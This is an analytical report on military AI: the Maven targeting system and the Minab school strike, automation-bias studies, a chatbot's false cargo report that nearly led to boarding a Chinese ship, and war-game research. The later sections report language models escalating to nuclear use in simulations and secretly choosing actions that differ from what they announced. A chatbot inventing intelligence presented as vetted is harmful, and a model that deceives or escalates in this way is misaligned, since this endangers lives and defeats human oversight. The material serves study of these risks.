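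There were also later chances to check the intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone began it for the first day's targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three people who told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to verify old intelligence again. Central Command's specialists in preventing civilian harm did not assess the site. ProPublica reports that cuts had reduced their team from ten people to one, with a handful of posts refilled. The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such old intelligence as a failure to do so.

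### What part AI played

In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and that it looked like a common human mistake. A similar mistake happened in 1999, long before Maven, when the CIA used old maps and misidentified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had checked the location, and American aircraft bombed the embassy, killing three people. Albergotti goes further than the officials, arguing that people put the school on the target list and that AI might have saved it, because software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel and an internet search would have found the school.

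Bloomberg's later investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, gives Maven a larger role. People involved in the internal review said Maven had recommended the site as a target for the first day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted those recommendations too much.

The two accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the database, Maven recommended a target based on the wrong entry, and officers accepted the recommendation. It is less clear whether the school would have survived without Maven. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. But a slower process might have forced commanders to choose fewer targets for the first day, and a building on a naval base in Minab might not have been among them.

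Defense One infers from the strike that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That may be true of the campaign as a whole, but it doesn't explain Minab well, because the entry there had been wrong for years before there was any time pressure. Haste probably mattered most at the end, when checking a recent image could still have stopped the strike.

Most of the missing facts are about the approval. No public account identifies who approved the school as a target, how long that person looked at it, or whether the screen showed the age of the intelligence. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call. He is very likely right, given the procedure, but an officer can make the final call without checking anything.

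### The changes reported in September 2026

By September, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises another Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has added more public information to the process and strengthened the rules for reviewing planned targets before a strike.

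These changes address the failure in Minab fairly directly. They could also make thorough checking practical. If the software flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took two hours to check, five teams could finish the 100 hours of work in a day. But reviewers might then stop looking at the other 950. Maven still cannot correct the official database, so an error that an analyst catches today may reappear in the next plan unless someone changes the entry by hand.

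### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

Several experiments have measured how often people accept wrong advice from a machine. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing, and decided at random whether the advice was right. Participants showed automation bias if they switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice.

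Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little trusted it too much. The effect levelled off among people who knew more. But very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both factual questions about it correctly. The participants were ordinary adults, so the study doesn't show how soldiers would do.

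*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports results from the same test, given in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, the cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for the civilians, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI. If ten of a day's 1,000 proposed targets were wrong, reviewers with the cadets' error rate would let through about one.

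Kahn and colleagues suggest that training may explain the difference, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task during practice, scoring 77 per cent against the civilians' 52 per cent. Most of the civilians were not American, and they took the test three years earlier, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-judged trust, but the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to a label. An officer who has heard that Maven is the most advanced system of its kind might do the same.

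The study also reports that cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make excessive distrust the more common problem. That figure looks too high because the study seems to include rounds in which the advice merely confirmed a cadet's first answer, leaving nothing to change. Each of the 236 cadets did five easy rounds, and four rounds in nine came with AI advice, which makes about 524 easy rounds with advice, and the study counts nearly all of them (516).

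The largest difference from real targeting is that participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice. An officer who works from a list sees the proposal first and may never form an independent view. The cadets also had no long queue of targets and no superior waiting for them to finish. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Those are the errors to expect once Maven flags suspicious targets and does not flag the rest.

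There is little other evidence from soldiers. Kahn and colleagues mention a 2024 study by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow and a 2025 one by Lushenko alone, which found that some military respondents trusted AI in theory but were cautious about how to use and oversee it. Such studies measure opinions about AI, not mistakes made while using it. Outside the military, a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people accepted more wrong advice from automation that was consistently very accurate than from automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate Maven may therefore produce fewer errors while its users become less likely to notice each one.

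### Lavender

The best-known account of approval as a formality comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine published interviews with the intelligence officers whom Hill and Gerras quote, including the one who spent 20 seconds on each target. The officers described a system called Lavender, which marked individuals as suspected members of armed groups. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's findings that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" and that the system was wrong up to 10 per cent of the time. If it were wrong about a tenth of the 36,000 targets that one officer described as waiting, 3,600 people would be wrongly marked.

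The Israeli military denied this. It told The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues partly agree with the military. They write, citing a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

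This is hard to settle from outside. The officers spoke anonymously, the army has an obvious interest in denying their account, and a rule that analysts must examine each target does not prove that they did. In Kahn and colleagues' account, people kept a form of control because commanders decided beforehand how much error to tolerate. If so, the control lay mainly in that threshold, and the later approvals added little. If a commander accepts a one-in-ten chance that a man on the list is not a fighter, an officer with 20 seconds to check has almost no way to tell whether he is.

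Keating sees the same excessive trust in Gaza, in Minab and in a false report about a Chinese ship's cargo, but the mistakes differ. Lavender reportedly misjudged people from patterns in data. The DIA's entry for the school was out of date, which anyone could have noticed by looking at a recent picture. More time per target would therefore have helped much more in Minab than in Gaza.

### Could such systems reduce civilian harm?

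Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which have some horrific accidents but, he says, far fewer fatal ones than human drivers. People also make terrible errors when they ignore a machine. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. They write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A tool that compares every target with recent images and public maps would probably have flagged the school in Minab. The argument that AI can reduce such errors is persuasive for AI used to find reasons not to strike but weaker for AI used to produce more targets, and Maven does both.

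Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. Computer vision has improved since then, so these figures may not apply to the system used in Iran.

Recognising an object correctly does not guarantee a lawful strike either. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes an attack in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The survivor, who lost an arm, said that he and the two friends who died were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, people misjudged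 who was in a vehicle that Maven had correctly detected.

Shabibi also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017, using records from the monitoring group Airwars. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) lists 64 alleged strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before, and 153 alleged strikes and at least 79 civilian deaths in the two years after. Recorded deaths roughly tripled, mostly because the number of strikes rose by a factor of 2.4. Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52.

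The share of strikes that reportedly harmed civilians rose from about one in seven to just over one in five. With so few strikes, a difference that large would appear by chance about one time in four even if nothing had changed. The Trump administration had also designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities shortly before Maven arrived. Until then, strikes there had to meet a standard of near certainty. The figures therefore don't establish that Maven made strikes more dangerous, but they also don't support its defenders' claim that it made them safer.

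A fair test would need records the Pentagon keeps secret. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) notes that the number of strikes in which Maven's algorithms played a part remains classified. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether Maven proposed the target, how old the intelligence was, how long people reviewed it and what investigators later found on the ground. They could then compare similar targets struck under the same rules, with and without Maven. They would have to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike, since Maven may also increase the number of strikes.

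Testing whether approval is a formality would be easier and would not require a war. In exercises, an army could add schools and clinics with outdated military labels to the target list, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch. This would be a better measure than the share of proposals that officers reject, because a low rejection rate could mean either careless officers or good proposals. Half the reviewers could write down their own assessment before seeing Maven's recommendation. If they caught many more of the planted sites than the other half did, the army would know that showing reviewers the recommendation first was reducing its control.

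## The false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because a false intelligence report said it was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had written the report with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Officials caught the mistake shortly before the boarding. Unlike the mistake in Minab, an old one that people had left in a database and nobody caught in time, this one came from an AI system.

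### What CNN's sources described

Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Their four unnamed sources all said the military had planned to intercept the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board it. One of those two and another source said military aircraft were already in the air, according to passages from CNN's story quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

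*US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (Mehta, 2026) traces the report to US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. An analyst there asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and got the cargo wrong. The analyst used AI again to put this answer into the usual format for intelligence reports, then sent the report out. Officials who examined the report before the operation discovered the chatbot's role and its error. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

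The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with finding the mistake, but CNN's own text credits officials who "dug deeper into the report". The difference matters because review by someone else is a much more dependable safeguard than relying on an analyst who happens to reconsider.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official said the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The chatbot's use of signals intelligence suggests it was a government system, since a public chatbot could have used that intelligence only if the analyst had pasted it in, which would be a serious security breach. The published accounts don't name the ship or the person who ordered the operation, or explain why officials looked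 at the report again.

Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. Central Command did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The Pentagon said the day the story appeared that it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, according to Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). None of these accounts mentions an inquiry. Many outlets carried the story, but they all relied on CNN's four sources, so their coverage does not make it more certain.

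### From the analyst to the commander

The report passed through several stages at which someone could have stopped it.

| Stage | What happened | What could have caught the error |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest data | Reading the manifest, or asking a cargo specialist |
| Answer | The chatbot identified nuclear components | Opening the documents that supposedly supported this |
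| Drafting | AI put the findings into the standard format | A label on AI-written claims, with their sources |
| Circulation | The report went to other parts of the military | A second analyst working from the original data |
| Planning | Commanders treated the report as accurate | Evidence of another kind, such as pictures of the loading |
| Before boarding | Officials examined the report and found the error | This check worked |

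The best check at the second stage depends on the kind of mistake the chatbot made. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* calls it a hallucination, meaning the chatbot made up its conclusion. In that case, anyone who looked for the supporting document would have found nothing. But CNN's description also fits a misreading of a real document. Vacuum pumps and carbon fibre, for example, have both civilian and nuclear uses, so a chatbot might draw too strong a conclusion from a manifest that lists them. An analyst who opened the manifest would find the pumps listed and might trust the chatbot's conclusion. To catch this mistake, the analyst would need to know what ordinary factories buy.

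The drafting stage probably did the most damage, because it hid the reason to doubt the analysis. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, notes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A commander who received a chatbot transcript would probably have asked who had checked it. American intelligence standards already require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and to separate evidence from judgement. A report that followed these standards would have disclosed that its main claim came from a chatbot.

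The commanders also had reasons to find the claim plausible. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that US Indo-Pacific Command, which directs the special operations command in Hawaii, had intercepted cargo of Chinese origin on its way to Iran. A second report of this kind would not have seemed unusual. Chatbots learn from what people have written, so their mistakes are also likely to sound plausible, and readers are least likely to question mistakes of that kind.

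The people planning the operation probably had more time to check than the Patriot crews or the officers in Minab did. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers about 28 kilometres an hour, so one that is 1,500 kilometres from port needs more than two days to arrive. That would be long enough for a second analyst to read the manifest. The planners had no reason to ask for this, because nothing in the report's form suggested that it needed checking.

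### How a mistake about cargo could become a crisis

If the boarding had gone ahead, the Chinese government would have seen armed Americans on a Chinese ship, with military aircraft overhead. Unable to see the chatbot's answer, it would have had to guess whether the United States had made a mistake, had good intelligence about this ship, or had begun to interfere with Chinese trade in general. These explanations call for different responses, and a government that expects more boardings might send warships to escort its merchant fleet.

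An invented example shows how strongly one boarding could affect this guess. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 10 per cent chance that Washington has adopted a policy of stopping Chinese ships. With such a policy, it expects a boarding like this one in a given month with a probability of 50 per cent. Without one, it expects a boarding by mistake with a probability of 2 per cent. After a boarding, the chance that the policy exists is

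(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.02) ≈ 0.74

so a single mistake would raise Beijing's estimate from 10 to 74 per cent. If Beijing thought such mistakes happened in 10 per cent of months, the figure would be only 36 per cent. Openness about AI errors could therefore make an innocent explanation easier to believe. But it would also give a convenient excuse to a government that had boarded the ship on purpose, and its rivals would know that.

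If China acted on its guess and sent escorts, they would look to American commanders like preparation for a fight, and the Americans might send more ships in turn. Each government could then point to the other's real movements as evidence of hostile intent, even though the original claim about the cargo was false. A local mistake can in this way produce strategic instability even if nobody wants a war.

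A boarding might not have gone that far. On 19 April 2026, American forces seized an Iranian-flagged ship in the Gulf of Oman, and President Trump said it contained "a gift from China". Beijing responded with denials, according to AFP's *China denies US-detained ship in Middle East contained 'gift' for Iran* (2026). But that ship was not Chinese, so the seizure is weak evidence of how China would react to armed men boarding one of its own.

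A closer precedent, which involved no AI, came in 1993, when the United States accused the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces followed the ship, which waited at sea for weeks until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. The inspectors found none of the chemicals. The episode caused lasting resentment in China but no fighting, partly because the two governments negotiated before anyone went aboard. The Maritime Executive's prediction of a significant diplomatic incident in 2026 therefore seems more plausible than the anonymous source's talk of war. A death during the boarding, or a Chinese warship nearby, could have made war much more likely.

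### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of one person stopping a false alarm came ten years before the *Yinhe* affair. On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from Soviet early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense, as less than four weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

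A missile from the United States would take about half an hour to arrive, so Petrov had only minutes. He told his superiors the alarm was false. He had expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, and told The Washington Post in 1999 that nobody starts a war with only five. He also knew the system was new and did not fully trust it. Operators watching the satellite images saw no missile, and ground radars did not confirm the launches, though they could not have detected missiles that early in their flight. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been certain. Investigators eventually concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for launches.

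Petrov and the analyst each received a machine's conclusion and had to decide what to tell superiors. But Petrov's alarm conflicted with what he expected of a real attack, whereas a Chinese ship carrying nuclear components to the Middle East fitted American suspicions. Petrov also knew how the warning system worked and where it was weak. The commanders in 2026 apparently did not know that their report came from a chatbot, so they could not have allowed for a chatbot's weaknesses even if they understood them.

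The comparison can also make both events look simpler than they were. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and even if he had passed on the alarm, Soviet leaders might have waited for radar confirmation. He doubted the alarm mainly because it showed so few missiles, but that reasoning could have been wrong, since an attacker might fire a few missiles first to destroy command posts. The officials in 2026 could check a report against documents, which is better than inferring an enemy's intentions from the number of missiles. They also had more time, and the immediate stakes were far lower.

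### Did the human checks work?

On one reading, the ship incident is reassuring, because people could stop the operation at each of its several stages and did so before anyone boarded the ship. No machine had authority to launch the operation. Intelligence contained errors long before chatbots existed, which is why armies review it.

A less reassuring reading is that every check but the last failed. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources described similar earlier errors and said that the military has no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Different organisations use different tools and safety procedures. Under its January 2026 AI strategy, the Pentagon aims to give AI models to three million civilian and military personnel, which would make such errors more frequent unless checking also improves.

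Which reading is right depends largely on why officials rechecked the report. If a rule required them to trace the evidence before boarding any foreign ship, the check would probably work again, but if someone merely found a sentence odd or happened to know the analyst, they caught the mistake by luck. They may also have taken more care because the ship was Chinese, in which case the same mistake about a small Iranian vessel might have gone unnoticed.

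Catching one false report is weak evidence that a review is reliable. A review that catches half of all false reports has a 50 per cent chance of catching the first one. A review that catches 90 per cent has about a 35 per cent chance of catching ten in a row (0.9¹⁰). To be 95 per cent confident that its review catches more than 90 per cent, the military would need about 29 independent cases without a miss. It could approach that number by examining the earlier errors that CNN's sources mentioned and by planting false reports in exercises. It would also have to count the false reports that led to action, because otherwise the record would contain only successes.

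On the published evidence, humans kept control, but the margin was narrower than it needed to be. The officials deserve credit for stopping the operation. But if staff first question the evidence when aircraft are in the air, control depends heavily on one review, which excited or hurried staff could easily skip.

### What the United States and China have agreed or discussed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. This was a political statement, not a treaty, and it provided for no inspections or penalties.

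The nuclear part would not have applied to the ship incident, because nobody was considering a nuclear strike. Even if it had covered conventional operations, the Americans would have complied with it, since people made every decision. The incident exposes a gap in the statement. A president who orders a nuclear strike because of a false AI-written warning formally controls the decision but has little control over the information behind it. The promise of prudence covers the ship incident, but it is too vague to guide an analyst's work.

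Experts from both countries have suggested going further. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) gives an American and a Chinese view of what the two governments could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. The Straits Times has also reported that American and Chinese security experts have proposed "nuclear-style safeguards" against AI risks. AI was expected to be on the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September 2026, six days after CNN's story.

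Nuclear safeguards have traditionally included several quite different measures, and some would suit a case like this better than others.

| Measure | Would it have helped with the ship? |
|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions | No, unless the crisis had later become nuclear |
| Rules for encounters between warships | Hardly, because the ship was a merchant vessel |
| Hotline between defence officials | Yes, before or after a boarding, if someone answered |
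| Prompt notice of accidents | Yes, after a boarding, if the other side believed it |
| Confirmation from two independent kinds of evidence | Yes, before the aircraft took off |

The United States and China have had a defence telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. An explanation would be more credible if Washington released the ship at once and showed Beijing some evidence of the error. Sharing evidence would be awkward, since it included signals intelligence.

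The last measure in the table comes from nuclear warning. The United States looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, such as satellites that detect a missile's heat and radars that track it in flight. The same rule would have required evidence of the ship's cargo that did not come through the chatbot, and a second chatbot reading the same manifest would not have counted. The rule would sometimes delay the interception of a real shipment, and for a small cargo the second kind of evidence may not exist. Commanders would then need a way to act on weaker evidence, perhaps by asking China to agree to an inspection in port. The United States could adopt such a rule without an agreement with Beijing.

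## War games with AI and the risk of unintended escalation

The crisis over the Chinese ship would have started with a mistake. Two armed forces can also get into a fight that neither wants while all their systems work as designed, because each side's systems react to the other's. Something similar happened harmlessly in 2011, when two Amazon booksellers let software set their prices for a textbook on fly genetics. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper, while the other set its price at about 1.27 times the first's. Both prices therefore rose by about 27% each round, or roughly elevenfold in ten rounds. The book reached 23.7 million dollars before one of the sellers intervened.

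An engineer inspecting either program alone would have found no fault in it. If two navies used planning software that always recommended ten per cent more patrols in a disputed strait than the rival had, the patrols would multiply in the same way.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

A "flash war" would be a conflict that automated forces start or widen by reacting to each other faster than people can intervene. Scharre and other writers on military AI took the term from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by more than five per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast.

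American regulators reconstructed the crash in a joint report that September. An investment fund used a program to sell futures contracts worth 4.1 billion dollars. The program sold in proportion to how much everyone else was trading, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and began passing them to one another. In one stretch of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more than before. This trading made the fund's program sell faster. The fall stopped when the futures exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading for five seconds. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices, some of them a penny a share.

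Enemies have no such protection. The Chicago exchange could stop every trader at once, without anyone's consent, because all their orders passed through its computers. No institution has that control over two enemies' weapons, and nobody can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

In other respects, war is less prone to sudden collapse than a market. Share prices can move at computer speed, but ships take days to arrive and even ballistic missiles take minutes. Software might set off an exchange of fire between units already in range of each other, or an exchange of cyber attacks, but leaders would usually have some time to decide whether the fighting should spread. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, argue that such time helped keep the Cold War's proxy wars from becoming wars between the great powers. Leaders had hours to decide, could talk to each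 other directly and recognised each other's nuclear limits. Kempkey and colleagues expect AI to shorten decision times, though they accept that it could also help people manage crises.

A pause by one side alone may even work better in war than in a market. In 2010, many firms' computers automatically stopped trading when prices moved too far, which left fewer buyers and made some of the falls worse. A warship that pauses its guns reduces the shooting, but the enemy may not pause. Rules against collisions carry less risk. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, ran a tabletop game about such rules with the Hoover Institution. Breaking Defense reports that the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China rejected or broke them.

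### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Speed can also cause a war before any weapon has fired. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, or fears the other is afraid of him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

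Suppose a government scores the possible outcomes of a crisis as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Outcome | Score with slow weapons | Score with fast weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody attacks | 10 | 10 |
| It attacks and the rival does not | 6 | 9 |
| Both attack | 3 | 3 |
| The rival attacks and it does not | 0 | 0 |

Peace has the highest score in both columns. If the rival attacks with probability *p*, waiting scores 10(1 − *p*) on average. With slow weapons, attacking scores 6(1 − *p*) + 3*p* on average, so waiting is better when *p* is below about 57 per cent. Fast weapons can destroy more of the rival's forces before it reacts, which raises the 6 to a 9. Waiting is then better only when *p* is below 25 per cent.

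Now suppose the government sees a 15 per cent chance that its rival is set on attacking. That is below 25 per cent, so it would wait. But the rival has the same worry about the government, and there is a further 20 per cent chance that a 15 per cent risk is enough to make it attack. The total is 35 per cent, so with fast weapons the government attacks, even though it never wanted a war and its rival probably didn't either. With slow weapons it would still have waited. Unlike the prisoner's dilemma behind the competition argument, this problem would disappear if the two sides trusted each other, because a government that was sure its rival wouldn't attack would prefer to wait.

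AI could worsen the problem by speeding up an attack, or by raising *p* when warning software misclassifies an exercise as preparation for war. It could also help by giving leaders good reason to believe that no attack is coming.

### RAND's game with automated forces

The American research institute RAND explored these dangers in a war game described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players made the decisions and could put their forces on different autonomous settings. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

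The players also used the settings to signal resolve. Schelling called this kind of move "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government deliberately gives up some control so that its rival will back down. An essay in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks is about how AI might affect such standoffs. The tactic works only if the rival notices the setting and understands it, and RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, particularly signals that someone wants to de-escalate.

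RAND called its study exploratory. The rules of the game set how fast the autonomous systems acted and how literally they followed instructions, so the game tested what people might do if such forces existed. It could not show how often real autonomous systems would cause a war.

### Language models in the war games of 2024

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same language model each govern an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The team ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, and did not tell the models that they were in a simulation.

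None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 days, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the scenario that began without any conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled, and nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of its actions. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike. A version of GPT-4 without the usual training in safety and following instructions did so in about 7 per cent of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it."

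The results depend partly on the scoring. Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation, then added up each country's scores for the day. A model that takes more actions therefore tends to score higher, and can look more dangerous than a more violent model. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-4 averaged 9.8 and Llama 2 averaged 4.4, although Llama 2 used violence, including nuclear weapons, and GPT-4 used none. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions.

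*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people, which Rivera and colleagues had not done. In its war game, 214 national security experts in 48 teams played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, the teams advised the American president on when to fire and how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then killed Chinese militia members by mistake, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game, each simulating a whole team's discussion.

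GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9 actions, respectively. On the other actions, the models were sometimes more aggressive than the experts and sometimes less. For example, they were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more for targeting.

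The study also found that telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities made it more likely to fire on Chinese vessels, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. Longer simulated discussions generally led to more aggressive choices. But describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference, which suggests that the models were not really simulating the people described to them.

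All these models are now several generations old, so the 2024 results are mainly useful as history. They showed that researchers could measure models' tendencies to escalate, and that small design choices could change the results.

### Newer models in nuclear crises

Newer models plan better, but they are not reliably more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The models had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

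At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, at least one side reached the level of threatening a full nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took a nuclear step, whether signalling or something more severe, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

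GPT-5.2's behaviour varied most with the circumstances. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A tester who had run only games without a deadline would have thought it the safest of the three models. Payne suggests that training on human ratings had given it a strong but not absolute preference for restraint. He acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so something else in those scenarios might explain part of the change.

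All-out nuclear war happened three times, but a model chose it only once, and that model was Gemini. The other two wars came from a rule that simulated accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming up to three steps more severe, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into full-scale war. The accident rate is an assumption, but the games show that once a leader has escalated most of the way, an accident can be enough to cause all-out war.

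*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on single decisions instead of whole games. The team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. They varied the country and the wording, asked every question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose a nuclear threat in 8 to 22 per cent of answers.

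The country that the models advised affected their choices more than the wording did. They chose a nuclear threat or strike 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because states have different nuclear doctrines and a good adviser might take them into account. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and mentioned the nuclear option increased the rate by at most 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models.

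The language of the question can also affect a model's answer. For *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent wrote nine rounds of a crisis between two invented countries and asked models only for the final move, so that only the language varied. Some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English, according to Jensen and colleagues' summary. An army that tested its software in one language would therefore know little about how it would behave when an ally's officers used it in another.

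### Models or rules?

GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's games and the CSIS test, with very different results. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games for Payne but chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers for CSIS. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a game offers many chances. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use nuclear weapons at least once in

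1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28 per cent

of games. The rest must come from something else, and the rules are an obvious candidate. In Payne's game, the side that took the more severe action on a turn generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A side that got far enough ahead won outright. Making a concession therefore usually meant losing ground, and the rules did not include the voters, allies and ruined cities that make real leaders hesitate.

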